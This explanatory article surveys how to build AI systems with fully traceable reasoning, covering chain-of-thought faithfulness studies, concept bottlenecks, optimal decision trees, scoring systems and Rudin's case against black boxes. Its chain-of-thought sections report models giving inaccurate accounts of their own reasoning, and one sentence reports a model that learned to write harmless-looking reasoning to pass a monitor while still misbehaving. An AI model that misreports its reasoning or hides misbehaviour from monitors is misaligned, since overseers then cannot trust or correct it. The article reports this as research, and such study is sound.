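# Building AI systems whose reasoning can be fully traced on a specific task

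## What it means for reasoning to be fully traceable

Traceability in artificial intelligence is the degree to which a person can follow how a system got from an input to its output. Most of the AI systems people now use are neural networks, which compute an answer through billions of numerical operations, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from those numbers. Older kinds of software work in steps that a person can check. A tax calculator applies rules that somebody wrote down, and a proof checker accepts a theorem only if each line follows from the lines before it. Anyone who doubts the result can find the step that looks wrong and run it again.

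A trace is the record of the steps a system took to get from an input to an output. Reasoning is fully traceable when the trace includes every step in terms a person can check, and when running the steps again gives the same output. No general-purpose AI system meets this standard. Some systems meet it on a narrow, specified task, and much of the work of building them is deciding how narrow the task has to be.

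Some researchers instead use "traceability" to mean keeping a log of the process around a decision. *Traceability and accountability by construction* (Wenzel, Köhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Decision Bill of Materials, a file that lists the raw datasets, the programs, the parties involved and the final decision, and uses cryptographic signatures to hold those parties to account. An auditor can then use logic programming to check whether the process met a certification standard. If a university screens applicants with software, for example, an auditor could use the file to find out which version of the model scored an application and who approved it, but if the model is opaque, not why the score was low. The log is still useful for tracing the model's reasoning, because replaying a computation requires knowing which program and data produced it.

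### Built in, or explained afterwards

A common way to account for a system's reasoning is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's behaviour after training. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, vary parts of the input, measure how the output changes, and estimate how much each part contributed. Researchers also train a small extra model, called a probe, to detect whether a particular concept is present in the network's internal numbers.

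The alternative is to make a system interpretable by construction, so that the trace is part of the computation. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey for the language-technology conference ACL, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) identify such systems by a criterion they call causal necessity. The readable parts must lie on the path that computes the answer, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. Editing a rule in the tax calculator meets this criterion because it changes the tax, whereas editing a LIME chart has no effect on the model.

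Gao and colleagues object to post-hoc methods mainly because they only approximate a model's computation. LIME fits a simpler model that imitates the original near one input. A probe can find a concept in a network even if the network never uses it. Methods that intervene on internal components get closer to the real causes, but they yield many small local effects that are hard to combine into an account of what the model does overall. This gap between explanation and computation is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes when the stakes are high.

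A trace or explanation is faithful if it matches what the system actually computed. An explanation can easily sound right without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The justification may be medically sound and useful to a doctor, but it is a false account of where the diagnosis came from.

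They break faithfulness into four requirements:

- The steps must be causally relevant. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step did no work.
- The conclusion must depend causally on the steps, and not on some factor outside them.
- The account must be complete, in the sense that it discloses every critical cause. It need not list every internal operation.
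- The reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards. The authors hold this one loosely, because a model can reason badly and an account can report the bad reasoning accurately.

One of their examples shows how a model's account of its reasoning can fail. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and it uses the Pythagorean theorem to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the question also includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32 cm, the model may write out the same derivation, put 32 in the last line, and never mention the hint. Most of the derivation is still correct, but it doesn't explain why the model answered 32.

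### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Each neuron in the network is a small unit that multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights.

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head may move information from the name "Ann" to the word "she" twelve words later. Every position has a residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those into probabilities for the next token.

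Ablation is the basic tool for testing whether part of a network matters. It means switching that part off, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. The result can mislead, and Barez and colleagues point to the Hydra effect, in which another route to an answer can take over when one is blocked, so a part that contributed to the answer may seem not to matter.

### Three degrees of traceability

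In an invented example, a text reads "Ann is Bob's mother. Bob is Carl's father", and the question is how Ann is related to Carl.

Reasoning is most traceable when every operation is readable, as in a rule list, a program or a proof. For example, given the facts *mother(Ann, Bob)* and *father(Bob, Carl)*, the rule "the mother of someone's father is that person's grandmother" gives *grandmother(Ann, Carl)*. The answer depends only on the two facts and the rule, and a reader can check all three.

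However, something had to turn the English sentences into those two facts. If a neural network did it, the only readable stage is the last one, where a rule combines the facts. Many image classifiers that their builders call interpretable work this way. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model extracts concepts such as "animal", "furry" and "short muzzle" from a picture and then uses only those concepts to classify it as a cat. According to the paper, existing methods may also extract "vehicle" from the same picture. Because the trace begins at the concepts, a reader can see that "vehicle" is wrong but not how the model arrived at it.

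At the lowest degree of traceability, the system puts its reasoning into words. For example, a language model writes "Ann is the mother of Carl's father, so she is his grandmother" and then answers "grandmother". This looks just like the rule-based system's answer. But the rule-based system can't reach its answer if an engineer deletes the rule, while nobody knows without a test whether the language model would still answer "grandmother" if that sentence were missing from its text.

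### Chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The comparison is fair. Chains of thought are appealing because the steps are already in words, and many researchers rely on them. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found 217 whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall share is an estimate.

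A transformer produces each token through a full pass over all its layers, with many components working in parallel, and the chain of thought keeps only one token from each pass. Even an accurate chain of thought would therefore omit the computation between any two words. It can also be wrong about that computation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They found components for adding something near 36 to something near 60, along with others that did the addition itself. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding column by column and carrying digits.

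Researchers measure how often a model's chain of thought leaves out a cause by planting one in the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each asked once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had picked that answer earlier, and another cited an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the answer that a text hint suggested. The chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference between models.

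Those percentages depend heavily on the counting method. They come from one language model that judged whether each chain relied on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of judges. It gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, so that hint ranked second lowest by one method and highest by the other. Young compared the classifiers with each other, not with human labels. The results still support the rough finding that a substantial share of chains leave out a cause that changed the answer.

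Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the inference from there to unfaithfulness. Any short text about a distributed computation must leave things out, they argue, so a missing hint may show only that the chain is incomplete. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the affected chains failed to mention the hint. They then measured whether those silent chains did any causal work. Write *p*(question, chain) for the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, and compare two averages:

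- direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original chain) − *p*(plain question, original chain)
- indirect effect = *p*(plain question, chain written under the hint) − *p*(plain question, original chain)

The indirect effect measures the influence of the chain's text alone, because the hint itself is no longer in the question. With the professor hint, it differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three datasets. So the chains did influence the answers, and the view that such text is mere decoration looks too strong. The paper reports that its judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Two of the paper's other tests showed the same pattern when repeated on chains without any of the hint's words.

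Even if Zaman and Srivastava are right, their argument is of very little help to someone who wants a trace. A record that reflects a hint's influence without mentioning the hint will mislead whoever checks it, whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, so that answering "no" to both is a contradiction, and collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the reverse question, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for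 places on different continents. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

The rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The better models had low rates, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The authors concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could produce some of the same contradictions without any after-the-fact justification. They also call consistency necessary but not sufficient. A model that never contradicts itself can still compute its answers differently from the way its text describes.

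Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the network for concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought. They then ablated these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The drop varied a good deal with depth and was largest in the middle-to-late layers. They conclude that establishing faithfulness requires a causal test, because it cannot be inferred from similarity between texts or between internal concepts.

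### Where the written steps do the work

The case for chain of thought is strongest on problems a model cannot solve without it. If the network has to write down an intermediate result to use it later, the text is part of the computation. The main evidence comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR suspected that earlier tests had used hints so easy that a model had no reason to write anything about them. Its researchers therefore took maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and supplied 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also measured how often a model could decipher each clue without writing anything, and classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if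 the rate was 1% or less.

Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. A second language model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, judged whether the solver had used one. It was right on 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one.

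This impressive result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR counts a chain as faithful if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step of working it out. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a chain that claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream still passes because it computes 16 and then adds 7. Under the strict definition, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

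Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be more faithful on hard tasks, and they recommend testing this task by task. But they note that in some experiments models solve more problems when allowed to produce meaningless filler tokens such as dots, so a model can need the extra tokens without relying on their content. They also cite work in which a model rewarded in training for passing a check on its chains learned to write harmless-looking ones while still misbehaving.

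Chain of thought is very useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether a model is cheating. A trace has to let a reader check each step and know that the answer came from those steps and nothing else. Chain of thought alone does not provide that assurance, and current evidence suggests that no amount of reading it will.

### Designs that put structure inside the network

Another option is to change the network. Gao and colleagues sort attempts to do this for language models into five design paradigms. Functional transparency gives the computation a mathematical form that people can inspect, such as a sum of curves, one for each input. Concept alignment ties internal variables to human concepts, usually with a concept bottleneck, a layer of named variables that the prediction must pass through. Representational decomposability splits the internal numbers into parts that people can handle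 separately. For instance, a Backpack language model stores several sense vectors for each word and predicts from a weighted sum of them. Explicit modularization divides the network into modules, with a router that chooses which ones handle each input, as in mixture-of-experts models. Latent sparsity induction keeps a fairly standard network but trains it so that few of its pathways are active at once. Each paradigm has drawbacks, most often less expressive power or harder training.

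The survey's criterion for inclusion is much less strict than full traceability. A mixture-of-experts model meets it because sending an input to a different expert changes the output. But the router's choices show only which experts processed the input, and each expert is usually an opaque network. Gao and colleagues also include hybrid models, in which some information bypasses the named concepts through a side channel to maintain performance. Someone inspecting such a model can see the concepts and their values but can't tell from them how much of the answer depended on the side channel.

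## Choosing the task and specifying the trace

The easiest way to get a fully traceable system is to pick a task that suits one. Such a task has four properties:

- Builders can delimit the inputs. They need to state the declared domain, the set of inputs for which they claim the system works, precisely enough that someone else could decide whether a given input belongs to it. "Questions about credit" is too vague, but "car loan applications with all nine fields filled in" is fine.
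- Someone can check the answers without relying on the system, for instance by looking them up or working them out by hand.
- The states between input and answer have names that users know. A loan officer knows what a debt-to-income ratio is, but there is no word for most of the numbers in a neural network's residual stream.
- Users can accept a refusal. A system with a declared domain has to turn away whatever falls outside it. That is tolerable if a loan officer can take over the application, and intolerable in the brakes of a moving car.

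Builders can also inflate a system's accuracy by making it refuse all but the easiest questions. Its accuracy therefore means little without its answer rate, the share of questions it answers.

### A suitable task and an unsuitable one

Predicting whether a mutation in a human protein is benign or likely to drive cancer is a suitable task. Researchers had trained a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to do this. Demirović (2025), in *Transparent AI by Design*, used the same data to find a single decision tree with three tests. Both models had an F1 score of around 93%, a measure that combines the share of dangerous mutations a model finds with the share of mutations it flags that are actually dangerous. The task has all four properties: each mutation is a row in a table, researchers can check predictions against known cases, each test in the tree uses a named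 column, and a researcher who gets no prediction can study the mutation another way.

The original researchers had also tried decision trees and found them unsatisfactory. Demirović blames this on the older training method they used. A failed attempt at a readable model is therefore weak evidence that the task needs an opaque one. He also warns that a high score doesn't make a model good, and an expert still has to confirm that it relies on sensible features.

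Detecting anomalies in video footage is an unsuitable task. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists it with image classification and speech recognition as a task where the most effective methods are likely to be opaque, because the inputs can have hundreds of thousands or even millions of dimensions. The system is also meant to catch the unexpected, so nobody can list the possible anomalies in advance. Two guards may disagree about whether a clip shows an anomaly, and if the system declines to answer at the wrong moment, it could miss an intruder. Builders could narrow the task to "does a person cross this painted line after 10 pm?", which has a checkable answer and parts that can be named (a person, a position, a line), although a neural network would still have to find the person.

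Whether a trace is worth the effort depends on the stakes. For data about people's behaviour or social circumstances, the ICO advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It is less strict about biological or physical data used purely for scientific insight. By that standard, interpretability matters more for a bank's loan model than for a laboratory's mutation model, unless doctors use the laboratory's model to choose treatments.

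### Writing the specification first

Demirović recommends that builders first specify what they want from a model as constraints and an objective. They then search for the best model that fits, inspect it, and revise the specification if the result looks wrong. The same order makes sense for traces, because builders who leave the specification until last will be tempted to define the trace as whatever their system happens to log.

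A trace specification should settle four points:

- Where the trace starts and ends. A lender's trace might start at the application form, or at a credit score it bought from another company, which then stays unexplained.
- Which steps the system may take. This should be a closed list, so that a checking program can reject any step that isn't on it.
- Which parts stay untraced, and what someone can still check about their output.
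- Who must be able to read the trace, and how long it may be.

Length matters because a model can be too long to read even when each line is readable. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives the example of a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, which takes 32,000 rules to write out. A single prediction uses one rule from each tree, so tracing it still requires reading 500 rules.

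### What people do with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works know when to trust it, as builders often assume. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. In the main design, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the multipliers or got the model as a black box. The model's predictions were almost identical across the groups.

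People who saw the two-feature model with its multipliers were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's multipliers corrected a large pricing error less than people who couldn't, even though the multipliers showed its cause. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The effect appeared in the first, second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people priced every apartment before they encountered the model.

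Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made readers focus on the numbers and overlook the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the transparent model's disadvantage disappeared. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Builders should include flags for unusual inputs in the system's specification, because the trace alone may distract people from them.

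In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result, though from only 42 people. They deliberately trained a model of bike rentals on little data, which gave it visible faults such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants saw a plot of how each feature contributed to the prediction, practised on 16 cases with feedback, and then predicted rentals for new cases. Their predictions were off by 99.31 rentals on average, compared with 120.56 for the model.

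However, when asked to pick out the regions where the model went wrong, they were right only 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. They did better on questions about how the model behaves, answering 48% correctly against 20% for guessing. So people beat the model while mostly failing to identify its faults, perhaps by using the feedback and common sense about cycling. Every participant had the plots, so the experiment can't show whether transparency helped. The half who could also question a chat assistant about the model did no better than those who got a written list of questions and answers.

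### Size, format and reader

Other experiments bear more directly on how to write a trace. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to run small models by hand on made-up data and analysed 930 sets of answers. The share who got the right output was 77% for a decision tree, 64% for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and 60% for a neural network with three hidden neurons. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of size from that of using a network. Even so, 77% is a poor result for small decision trees, which many regard as the most readable format.

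No single format is best for every task. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a neural network's output from a decision tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two. On data about mushrooms, people with the tree in view were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people with weights. The tree group's accuracy fell to 63.9% when they worked from memory, so anyone who has to check rules should have them on screen. On data about wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned weights (72.3%) than if they had learned a tree (63.9%). The tree and the weights only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of cases, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made some mistakes. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, and a real system's users won't all have passed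 one.

Layout can matter a lot too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten worked solutions each to school maths problems, with an error planted in nine of the ten solutions. Students who read the solutions as plain text found the wrong step 66.1% of the time. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram, with values as nodes and operations as the links between them, found it 85.2% of the time. Students using step-by-step text with highlighting or a code-like layout found it about 80% of the time. The study also reports how often students correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong, but that number is less useful because a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. The solutions were a language model's written reasoning, so the study tests how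 well people find errors in that text, not whether the text is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Different readers also prefer different formats. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read financial rules in four formats and understood all of them, answering 92–100% of questions correctly. Finance and risk staff preferred a directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred rules with points in 72% of theirs. AI researchers who choose the format for finance staff will therefore probably choose the wrong one.

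People seem to be fairly good at noticing when a model misreads something they can see for themselves. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) let participants change the named concepts that a model had detected. The odds that they changed a concept were 0.19 times as high when the model had detected it correctly as when it hadn't. People also change concepts out of curiosity. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay users of an accurate model mostly adjusted concepts in ways that seem to have helped them learn how it worked. Experts in the same study said they gave the model's predictions little weight, so a readable model may still have little influence on the people it is meant to help.

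### Matching the task to a design

Once builders know the task and the reader, the choice of design is often fairly obvious. There are five main designs, each suited to a different kind of task.

| Type of task | Way of building | What people can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions from named fields, such as loan applications | Rules, decision trees and additive scores | The whole path from the fields to the decision | Poor fit for images and free text; large models are too long to read |
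| Exact procedures, such as sorting a list | Readable programs | Every operation, which they can also rerun | Someone, or some search method, has to find a complete program |
| Questions whose answers follow from a short text, such as kinship questions | Translation into symbols, followed by a logical derivation | Every inference from the facts to the answer | The translation stays opaque, and its errors carry through to the answer |
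| Recognising things that experts describe by visible features, such as bird species | Concept bottleneck | The concepts and how they lead to the label | People have to choose the concepts and usually label examples; the detection of concepts stays opaque |
| Narrow language behaviours that nobody has written rules for, such as closing a quotation mark | Networks with very few connections | The few connections behind the behaviour | Training takes far more computing power, and people must still work out what each part does |

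Some tasks call for a combination of methods. For example, a hospital could use a concept bottleneck to describe an X-ray and a rule list to turn the description into a referral.

### The specification of a kinship system

An invented system that answers questions about families shows what a complete specification might look like. The choices and numbers in it are illustrations.

- Input: a text of up to five English sentences, and a question of the form "How is Ann related to Carl?" Both people must appear in the text by name, and no two people may share a name. The text may use twelve relation words: mother, father, daughter, son, sister, brother, grandmother, grandfather, granddaughter, grandson, aunt and uncle. "Sister" and "brother" mean full siblings.
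- Output: one of the twelve words with its derivation, or a refusal with the reason.
- Start and end: the trace starts with a list of facts, each next to the sentence it came from, and ends with the answer or refusal on the user's screen.
- Allowed steps: the system may apply a rule from a published list to facts already in the trace. It may do nothing else.
- Untraced part: a language model turns the sentences into facts, and nobody can read how.
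- Reader: an adult with no training in logic or programming, who has the text and the rules in view. A derivation may have at most eight steps.

The task is limited to five sentences so that a reader can check the untraced part. Comparing the fact *mother(Ann, Bob)* with "Ann is Bob's mother" takes a second or two, but most people would skip the comparison if there were fifty sentences. The definition of siblings excludes half-brothers because otherwise the rule "your brother's mother is your mother" would sometimes be false, and the system could reach a wrong answer even when every step followed the rules.

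The list of allowed steps also forces some refusals that will look silly. Suppose the text is "Bob is Carl's father" and the question is how Carl is related to Bob. Most people would answer "son", but the system has to refuse because nothing in the text establishes that Carl is male and no rule allows it to guess from a name. Its builders could add such a rule, but it would fail for names like Robin or Kim.

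The system also has to refuse if the text is "Ann is Bob's aunt" and the question is how Bob is related to Ann, since "nephew" and "niece" aren't among the twelve words. Adding them would raise the answer rate, but it would also give the builders more rules to get right and readers more rules to check.

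## Rules, decision trees and additive scores

Some models are small enough to print on one page and work through by hand. They mostly use tables of data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as income. A rule list checks conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds. A decision tree applies a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. An additive score assigns points for each feature and adds them up. The trace of such a model is faithful because it covers the whole computation. People disagree about how much accuracy these models lose.

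### Searching for the best small tree

Most software grows decision trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates the training cases, then the next best, and never goes back, so a poor first question can take many later ones to repair. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, instead look for the tree with the lowest value of this objective:

*R*(tree) = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

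λ is the penalty for each leaf in the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point.

With only ten yes/no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees up to four questions deep, which is too many to try. Hu and colleagues instead use branch and bound, which keeps track of the best objective found so far. For each partly built tree, it adds up the errors in the leaves it has decided to keep and the penalty for all the leaves. Growing the tree further can't undo those errors or remove any leaves, so this sum is a lower bound on the objective of every tree that could grow from it. If the bound is no lower than the best objective so far, the search can discard the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. When no partial trees are left to examine, the best tree found is provably optimal.

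An invented example with 100 past loans shows the arithmetic:

| Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt | 29 | 0 |
| Late payments, low debt | 7 | 9 |
| No late payments, high debt | 2 | 18 |
| No late payments, low debt | 2 | 33 |

Each leaf predicts its more common outcome, and λ is 0.05. A tree with a single leaf predicts that everyone repays. It misclassifies 40 applicants and scores 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. A tree that splits only on late payments misclassifies 9 + 4 = 13 and scores 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23. A tree that splits only on debt misclassifies 27 and scores 0.37.

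Next, the search considers trees that split on debt first, keep the low-debt leaf, and split the high-debt leaf again. The low-debt leaf has 9 errors and any such tree has at least three leaves, so its score is at least 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. That is worse than 0.23, so the search discards these trees without evaluating the second split.

A second bound finishes the proof. Any tree makes the same prediction for all applicants in the same row of the table, so every tree misclassifies at least 0 + 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 of them. A tree with three or more leaves therefore scores at least 0.11 + 0.15 = 0.26, so the tree with the single question about late payments is the best. The second bound alone would have been enough in this small example, but it is weaker on real tables, which have more columns and fewer identical rows.

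"Optimal" here means optimal on the training data for a chosen λ. If λ were 0.01, a tree that also split applicants with late payments by their debt would have the better score, 0.14 against 0.15.

Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite an average gap of one to two percentage points, although it reaches ten on some datasets. Exact methods also scale poorly to hundreds of features or deep trees. Babbar and colleagues found that most of the harm from greedy choices occurs near the top of a tree, so their algorithm searches thoroughly there and greedily near the leaves. On a bike-rental dataset, it took about ten seconds, compared with about a thousand for an exact method, and lost very little accuracy.

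Finding an optimal small tree is useful even when the gain is small. If the optimal tree performs badly, its builders know that the cause is the size limit rather than a poor search, so they can allow more leaves or look for better features.

### Points and curves

Scoring systems are even simpler to use than trees. Doctors have developed hundreds of them by hand. Algorithms can now choose the points, and one called RiskSLIM produced a system for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. The system has five items: two about the number of prior arrests, one about arrests under local ordinances, and two about age. Four items add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73.1%, and 3 means 88.1%. These percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score − 1)), but the user only needs to look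 them up.

RiskSLIM restricts the points to whole numbers, for instance from −10 to 10, and minimises prediction error plus a penalty for every item with non-zero points. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is simpler but tends to give inaccurate scores. Choosing whole-number points by hand is also hard. One doctor spent months adding and removing items and rounding their points before he used the algorithm.

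A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani with the idea in 1986. Its formula is:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, *b*₀ is a starting value, and each *f*ᵢ is a curve that shows how much feature *x*ᵢ adds or subtracts. The function *g* sets the scale. For apartment prices it can leave the expected price unchanged, while for a yes/no outcome it usually converts a probability into log-odds. To trace a prediction, a reader looks up one value on each curve and adds them to *b*₀. Because the curves can bend, the model can assign high risk to both very low and very high blood pressure, which a fixed number of points per unit can't do.

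However, the formula gives each feature the same effect whatever the others are. Warm weather might bring out cyclists at noon but make no difference at 3 am. To capture this, builders add interaction terms of the form *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), as in the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model. But then the temperature curve alone no longer gives the effect of temperature, and with 20 features there are 190 possible pairs.

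Builders can plot each pairwise interaction as a contour map, so many still call the model transparent. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that the maps are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. The objection is fair, because a trace should let readers judge whether a value is sensible as well as look it up. Koike restricts each interaction to a simple hill-shaped function. On six datasets, this matched the accuracy of additive models without interactions and came close to that of models with unrestricted interactions.

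### Rudin's argument

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known case for using readable models. She argues that any post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in places the user can't identify. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box.

She also gives practical reasons. American courts use a proprietary risk score called COMPAS, and judges have to combine it with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. That is hard to do without seeing what the score already includes. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

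The most contested part of the argument is whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a full black box. Her claim mainly concerns properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find false assumptions and errors in the data, and fixing those improved predictions significantly.

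Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that organisations selling black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London raised the more basic objection that, in medicine, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

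### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin's main example is predicting recidivism. An algorithm called CORELS, which finds optimal rule lists, produced the following model from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
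- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These three rules had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS. This reflects poorly on COMPAS but is fairly weak evidence for the general claim, because COMPAS is secret but not necessarily strong. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites more directly relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted recidivism about equally well.

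The example is better evidence for the value of a visible model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't settle this by inspecting the model. With the rule list, anyone can see that race is not an input and can instead debate whether prior offences are a stand-in for it.

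*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence by comparing many methods on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The strongest methods are now mostly tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables that then use the rows of a new table as examples. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, every method in TabArena's top ten is either a foundation model or an automated system that picks and combines models.

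Linear models, the simplest additive scores, do badly against methods such as boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026), another developer's report, gives October 2026 results for BeyondArena, a related benchmark with 142 datasets. The leading method had a rating of 1,429, LightGBM (a tuned set of boosted trees) had 1,150, and the best version of the linear model had 908. By the Elo formula, that linear model should lose to LightGBM on about three in four classification datasets, where the answer is a category, and nine in ten regression datasets, where it is a number. The linear model's average gap to the best method on each dataset was 29%, compared with 17% for LightGBM.

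This is a real problem for the view that readable models usually lose no accuracy, but the evidence is limited. The BeyondArena leaderboard includes no sparse trees, scoring systems or curved additive models, so it tests only the least flexible readable models. TabArena also scores methods on fixed datasets, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that further work on the features could change the ranking. Rudin argues that readable models help people do that work.

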